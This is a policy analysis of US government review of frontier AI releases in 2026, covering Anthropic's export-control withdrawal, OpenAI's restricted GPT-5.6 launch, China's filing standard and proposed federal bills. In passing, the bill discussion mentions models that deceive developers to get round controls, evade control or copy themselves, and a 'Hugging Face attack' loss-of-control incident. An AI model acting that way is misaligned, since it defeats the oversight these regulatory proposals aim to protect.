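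Officials then argued for weeks over how restrictive and compulsory the review should be. In May President Trump pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government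 access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would receive the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't meet the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

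Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, which is narrower than a ban on licensing. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The president gave up little in section 3(c), because he could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without a statute to rely on, as the legal site Just Security notes. The Commerce Department kept its power over exports and used it ten days later.

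### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model already on public sale. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

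The government didn't publish its reasons. Press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggest that another American company had told senior officials about a way round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government gave the public no evidence that contradicted the company's account.

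Anthropic had also cooperated with government testing before the launch. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Its cooperation gave the company no assurance about what the government would do afterwards.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Although the dispute had been about one bypass, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company fell short.

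Mayer Brown calls the legal theory novel. The department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and businesses had relied on that advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under the controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The administration would approve customers one at a time, using unpublished criteria, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration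 cites national security concerns*.

OpenAI complied reluctantly on 26 June. It had planned an open launch, and it wrote that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after saying it had received a green light from the government, as Fortune (2026) reported.

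The White House denies giving permission for a release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. The official cited the June order and described all testing and meetings as voluntary.

The denial accurately describes the order's text, and nobody has produced a legal instruction to OpenAI. But the government had just taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. A source also told Axios that Lutnick had wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6. If so, at least one cabinet member thought approval was part of the process.

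The government reportedly extended its control over access in July. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early partners. Two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models, and one of them said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. The administration reportedly controlled access through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. CNBC's account survives in a repost, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), and relies on anonymous sources. The White House repeated its denial.

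### The unpublished August framework

The administration showed its finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August and decided not to publish it. The public knows about it only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* reports that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that the text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risk". A mixed group of officials would carry out each review, with no single office in charge.

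During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees" would have limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" as the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework restricts internal use, which California's definition of deployment excludes. But officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a company may have been using a model internally for months before submitting it.

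The framework reportedly excludes open models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release. This is hard to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. A voluntary American review couldn't have bound Moonshot, but it could have covered American open models. Nolan reports disagreement about whether the exclusion helps open-model companies. Some observers think it leaves them fewer obstacles to catching up, while others argue that it may push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved".

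CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

In Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now sets the standard, picks the early users and decides when the public may have the model. The export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to any company that declines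 to cooperate.

Critics on the right agree. By 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the order an involuntary preapproval regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan much the same in August.

Government review was compulsory in practice for Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, and it may still be. The requirement was explicit for Anthropic, which for 18 days needed a licence to serve foreign users. The evidence for OpenAI is less clear-cut but still persuasive. OpenAI restricted a launch against its stated wishes and opened it to the public only when officials were satisfied. The evidence is thinner for models released after August, because outsiders can't read the framework and don't know what would happen to a developer that refused a review.

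Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and make approval a legal requirement.

### CAISI's independence

The June order gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since lost much of its autonomy. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

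According to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. The administration had removed Collin Burns from the post in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

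CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, though it and the UK's AISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. In a June letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a senior House Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify reported decisions to remove documents about the centre's testing agreements and to block it from publishing its assessments.

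Some people think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, both of which it needs on its present budget. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. If that happened, outsiders would have no way to know, because the centre currently publishes nothing.

### How China's filing system works

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC reads this category broadly enough to include ordinary public chatbots.

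A company first tests its service or hires an assessor to do so. It then sends the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China documents on its training data, blocked keywords, test questions and results. The provincial office reviews the file, can question the model directly, and passes the case to the national office. An approved service receives a filing number and appears on a public list, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. A company that only builds an app on another company's filed model can use a simpler local registration.

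China's filing process is much closer to a licence than a notification, because a company that opens a covered service without completing it breaks the rules. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to the public in mainland China.

### From technical document to national standard

The 2023 measures left "security" vague. In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, addressed this with a technical document, TC260-003, which set out what companies' assessments should contain. The committee then put a revised version through the formal procedure for national standards. The authorities published it in April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

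The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, which nobody has to follow on that ground alone. It has practical force because regulators judge filings against it. Its pass marks are:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
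| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. It has to answer questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer has to train the model to talk about politics in an acceptable way rather than just block the subject.

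These pass marks would be far too loose for catastrophic risks. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but a filter that let through one in ten requests for help with a nerve agent would be nearly useless. Companies also write their own question banks, so they can train their models on questions similar to those in the test. The regulator's own questions give some protection against this.

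### Political content and catastrophic risk

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", nine are forms of discrimination, five concern commercial wrongdoing, seven concern personal rights such as privacy, and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services. Only three are plainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism.

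That count understates the political emphasis. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The refusal tests concentrate on the same two groups, and many of the questions that a model must answer are also political.

None of the 31 risks is about biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or loss of control. TC260-003 urged companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test for these abilities. The joint CAISI and AISI assessment of Kimi K3, which Khanna quotes, found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A developer could meet every pass mark in the Chinese standard without fixing such safeguards.

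Chinese experts have proposed ways to fill the gap, but none of these proposals binds developers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework for frontier models, with "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that act as early warnings. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons. Qiao and colleagues also want tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment. An earlier model law, drafted by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would have required a licence for AI on a published list.

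### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None: a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework | A public standard with numerical pass marks |
| Appeal | The June order creates no enforceable rights | No special procedure, but general administrative law allows reviews and lawsuits |
| Speed | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No fixed deadline for the security review, which often takes months |
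| Equal treatment | Leading closed models, with partners reportedly chosen case by case | The same written rules for every covered public service |

China's advantage on appeals is smaller in practice than on paper, because few companies would want to sue a regulator that must also approve their next product. In the United States, a company that receives an informal request has no formal decision to challenge, whereas the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was a legal act that someone could challenge in court.

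The American process has been faster. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its restricted preview began. In China, Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August. It was among the first services approved, though the government was still writing the rules for most of that time. But two weeks allows only a limited search for dangerous capabilities.

Published criteria don't by themselves make a test worthwhile. China tells companies exactly what to achieve, but mostly on matters unrelated to catastrophic harm. The American benchmark addresses a more serious danger and may measure it well, but only people with security clearances can judge whether it does.

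### What a secret or informal rule costs

Even if the government was right that the Fable bypass was dangerous, its letter didn't tell Anthropic what to fix. Other developers may have had the same weakness and learned nothing useful from the episode. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models were likely to face similar restrictions.

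Secrecy also prevents honest officials from showing that they acted fairly. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected retaliation. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but under an unpublished framework the public might never find out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that when government approval is the only obstacle between a laboratory and its revenue, the government can extract concessions unrelated to safety.

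Developers may also become less willing to cooperate. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials before they asked it to hold the model back. A company that expects early access to lead to restrictions of unknown length has a reason to share less or share later. Restrictions also hurt customers, as when businesses around the world lost access to Fable overnight without knowing when it would return. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to impose such restrictions a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to build its own models.

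Informal action has the advantage of speed. The Commerce Department took two models off the market within hours, which no legislature could have done. A government also has good reason to hide the details of an unpatched flaw, and to keep its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. But these reasons don't justify hiding which office decides, what kinds of capability it looks for, when it must answer or how a developer can appeal. An agency could explain its concern to the developer in confidence, set a date on which the restriction expires unless renewed, and publish its reasons once the flaw is fixed.

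## Who tests and who may block a release in the proposed US laws

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, but several members had written bills that would establish federal review in law. Such a bill has to say who tests a model, who can block its release and what that person must prove. It also needs a time limit, a rule for reviews that run late, and a way for developers to appeal. The rule for late reviews matters because a bill that allows a model's release when the reviewer misses a deadline protects the public much less than one that holds the model back.

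*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

### How the House bill changed

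FRONTIER started as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have required large developers to plan for risks before releasing a new model, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is ten times its present budget. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it run a system of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government to check developers. Developers that broke the rules would have faced fines and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft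 would not have given anyone the power to halt a model solely because it was dangerous.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates 23 July. It would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to stop a model. The sponsors also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, and added cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls to the incidents that must be reported. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

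The sponsors also made a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the regulator instead of CAISI, but provided no budget for the office. They dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections.

Each new version of the bill would override less state law than the last. The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The July bill would have overridden only state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, though those duties make up most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, but Trahan has said the two are still talking.

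### What the July version required

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verifier to assess its safeguards continuously. About five companies would qualify as very large.

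Under the July bill, a laboratory with $40 million in revenue would have to produce a transparency report, which the June draft would not have required. But the higher tiers apply only to laboratories that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so this laboratory could spend $10 billion of its investors' money and still not need a verifier. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, which looks like the wrong direction. Neither the transparency report nor the emergency power would apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it was.

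The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one, and it leaves a largely political judgement to a private firm. The developer can still release the model if the verifier finds that the risk is greater. The Commerce Secretary can block the release only if they find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades control.

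A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for one violation on one day is more than a third of a day's revenue, while SB 53's maximum is less than an hour's revenue.

### Who decides, and what they must prove

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October. The details here come from Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

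| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July version | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The model lacks approval |
| SAFE draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
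| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophic harm |

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the private verifiers and the power to block models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

Imminence is an awkward test for a model that nobody has released. A company could concede that its model would help an amateur attack a power grid and still argue that no attack is imminent, because no attacker has the model yet. A judge might reject that argument, but the government would need that ruling before the release date. The test is better suited to an emergency, such as a model that has already escaped its developer's control, than to a routine decision about a new product.

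MONITOR avoids this problem by making approval a condition of release. The government doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, and a developer that provides weak evidence has to wait. Given METR's October findings, Anthropic would be able to release its own models under its draft, while a licensing authority could require better evidence first.

Anthropic's draft is considerably weaker than the system Amodei proposed in June, in which the government could block a model after bad test results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. One reason to think so is that the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework. But the July version of FRONTIER has a similar clause, which makes the Secretary's emergency order the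 only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The larger difference is that FRONTIER lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a judge before acting.

Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models, in a letter that gave no specifics. Courts can issue temporary orders within days, so a hearing doesn't have to cause a long delay if the department has its evidence ready. But the department might not have it ready if the danger turns up shortly before a launch.

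FRONTIER's July version deals with secrecy more directly. Every order must state its basis, what it restricts and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer can ask for a quick administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington and on to the appeals court. Congress receives a copy of each order. Under a licensing system such as MONITOR, a developer is more likely to be harmed by waiting for a decision than by an order, so a right of appeal would help little unless it also covered delay. The SAFE draft's sponsors promised due process when they published their outline, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

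### One model under three bills

Suppose a company with $8 billion in annual revenue and $12 billion in recent AI spending trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its staff want to start using the model for research ten days later, and it plans a public release on day 60. Testing takes 30 days and shows that the model could help an amateur black out a city. The timeline is invented, except for FRONTIER's 72-hour limit on referrals.

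| Day | FRONTIER, July version | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: training ends | The company's verifier starts testing | A verifier starts testing | Government evaluators start testing |
| 10: staff want to use the model | They can start | They can apparently start, since approval concerns release | They wait for the tests |
| 30: testers find the danger | If the verifier judges the risk imminent, it must tell the Secretary by day 33 | The verifier reports the result | The model fails the government's standards before staff have used it |
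| 60: planned release | The company can release the model unless the Secretary has issued an order | The company can't release the model without approval | The Secretary can block the release |

Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on day 33 after a preliminary look at the evidence. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days, on day 78. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until day 168, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. An order could also stop the company's own staff from using the model, though by day 33 they would have been using it for more than three weeks.

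The Secretary would not have to issue an order, however. If the verifier thought the danger was serious but not imminent, it would not have to refer the model, and the company could release it on day 60. In that case, MONITOR would let the government refuse approval, and SAFE would let the Secretary block the release as unacceptably dangerous.

If the developer were smaller, with revenue of $3 billion, FRONTIER would not require it to retain a verifier. The Secretary could still stop the model, but might learn of the danger only from the company's own reports. If the testers missed the danger, the company could release the model under any of the three bills.

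### Late reviews and too few staff

Thorough reviews under these bills would require enough staff to carry them out. A team that spends 30 days on each model can complete about 12 reviews a year if it works without a break, so the agency would need three teams if the law covered 30 releases a year. Senator Mark Warner's bill provides for access 45 days before release. A team that used all 45 days for each review would complete about eight a year, and the agency would need four teams for the same 30 releases.

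With only two teams and 30-day reviews, six of the 30 models would go unreviewed each year. If the law allows release when time runs out, those six reach the public untested, as if they had been given a waiver. If the law requires approval, they wait, and after a year a newly submitted model would join a queue of six and wait about 90 days for testing to start. The agency could clear the queue by cutting each review to ten days, but its teams would then be more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

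Real demand would be spread less evenly than this. Developers often launch models within weeks of their rivals, so an agency with enough staff for the year could still be short-staffed in a busy month. If each of the 30 models also needed one new review after a substantial modification, the agency would need five teams instead of three.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June, would require CAISI to evaluate each covered model before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to do the evaluations. If Congress kept the agency small, companies would then have little to fear from a review.

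The US Food and Drug Administration uses two rules for late reviews. A company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plan, unless the agency objects. But the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long the review takes. A similar approach could work for AI. Developers could release small modifications if the agency didn't object in time, but would have to wait for approval to release the most capable new models. The agency would still need a deadline for reviewing those models and a duty to explain any extension. Otherwise, a developer could wait indefinitely without getting a decision it could challenge.

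The July version of FRONTIER didn't have an automatic release rule, because developers didn't have to wait for approval. But its regulator would still have had a lot of work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists duties such as licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports, adjusting the law's thresholds and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The office would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing verifiers. It could have charged fees for handling developers' disclosure statements, but these would have been a poor substitute for the $100 million a year in the June draft. A separate fee for each model review would be better, because the number of testers could then grow with the number of models.

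The SAFE draft probably needs the most public staff, since its evaluators would work inside the companies. With five large developers, the government would need at least five teams, and couldn't easily move a team from one company to another during a busy month.

### Private verifiers

The arguments for private verifiers are mainly skill and speed. Fathom, an organisation that promotes them, likes FRONTIER because it would license competing firms and let them improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The government could revoke a firm's licence if its work proved unreliable. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, expects outside evaluation to build expertise beyond the executive branch and reveal how companies use their models internally. Private firms can also pay higher salaries than a federal agency,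 which helps them recruit specialists whom a handful of laboratories also want to hire.

The Institute for Security and Technology is less sure that a market of private testers is necessary. It thinks that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The government also has classified intelligence and secure computers that private testers lack, although its testers would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use them.

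Government testers aren't necessarily neutral, though. CAISI has lost much of its autonomy to the White House this year, and an administration could go easy on a friendly company or find fault with an unfriendly one. The Commerce Secretary would appoint FRONTIER's under secretary. A private verifier is less exposed to political pressure, but it has a conflict of interest if the developer pays its fees.

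Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rules out paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator on a fixed fee still has an incentive to please the company so that it is hired again. Credit-rating agencies had much the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous agency.

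Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several safeguards:

- auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess;
- standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor;
- people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, observe a waiting period;
- auditors choose their own measures and criteria, and companies may correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions;
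- a non-profit body inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American companies.

They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. For example, developers could pay into a common fund and the regulator could assign the verifier. The developer would still bear the cost but couldn't reward a favourable report with another contract. FRONTIER's July version has the company hire its own verifier, and relies on licensing and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

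Independence is not much use without access. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on what the company provides | Recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
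| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

FRONTIER's July version gives verifiers access to unredacted records at any time, which looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But no audit available today can rule out serious deception by the company being audited. A law that relies on verifiers therefore relies partly on the developer's honesty, so penalties for lying to a verifier matter as much as the verifier's technical skill.

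Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They recommend that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. A yearly audit can show whether a company follows its procedures, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a recently finished model.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom, so they may gain from a law that requires audits. But their proposals would also make auditors' work harder and make auditors easier to punish, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the proposals.

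### SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities

Under the SAFE draft, CAISI could regulate how companies develop models as well as review finished ones. It could require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep to those limits. It could also make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

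A limit on capabilities might, for example, bar a company from more than doubling in a year the length of the longest software task its models can reliably complete. If the next model could handle tasks three times as long, the company would have to hold it back or slow its research. Such growth is hard to measure, because a company could meet the limit by testing its models badly, and a model that already gets top marks on a test can't show further growth on it. In its critique of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology argued that a duty to monitor recursive self-improvement can't bind anyone until researchers agree how to measure it, an objection that also applies to limits on capabilities.

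Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check than limits on capabilities, because auditors can compare a company's records with its chips and electricity use. But better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, so CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit. It would probably also need the authority to reject a limit that is too high, since a company that chose its own could set it above anything it expected to reach.

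SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If that rule had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without waiting for a regulator to act. Liability gives a developer a reason to contain its models even when no evaluator is watching, though it offers little protection against a disaster that costs more than the company could pay.

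Most of these measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if the president signed it in January 2027, they would not take effect until July 2028, six months later than California's bills on their ordinary schedule. Thomas Woodside's warning that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027 therefore applies even more strongly to SAFE. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but at first the government would not yet have placed its evaluators inside the companies.

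The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards that could survive a challenge, but not every duty needs the same delay. The Institute for Security and Technology considers transparency the part of OpenAI's plan that could be set up fastest, because company frameworks and SB 53 already provide templates. Congress could start SAFE's reporting duties within months and let evaluators into the companies as soon as they are hired, while keeping the full 18 months for the standards that models must pass.

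## Legal obstacles to binding rules

Companies would probably challenge a binding rule on AI releases in an American court soon after it took effect, because a company that can't sell its best model has a strong reason to sue. The drafter's first problem is whether the agency has the authority to issue the rule. If it doesn't, a court can strike the rule down without considering whether the tests are any good.

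### Whether the agency has the power

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require "clear congressional authorization" before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had the power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and used it to push coal plants towards producing less electricity or subsidising cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that such general wording didn't authorise so large a change to the energy market. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* describes the doctrine as a threat to AI rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that licensing AI models would undoubtedly raise a major question, since private investment in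 AI passed $100 billion in 2024.

A president who cites national security to justify an AI order could still lose in court. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that an emergency powers law didn't authorise the president's tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough to decide the case. A company challenging an AI order could therefore persuade some justices with the doctrine and others with the text alone.

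Existing statutes offer three main routes to a licensing system, all weak. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and nobody challenged his order in court before President Trump revoked it. But Mark and Scher point out that the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence. It might support a duty to report, but it's a poor basis for blocking a model's release.

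The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic relied on export control law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible". The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, and the department can require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter. A model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled cyberweapon.

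Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with this theory. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from every country. It targeted the models and didn't mention particular answers. A user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code, and the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, but its own rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

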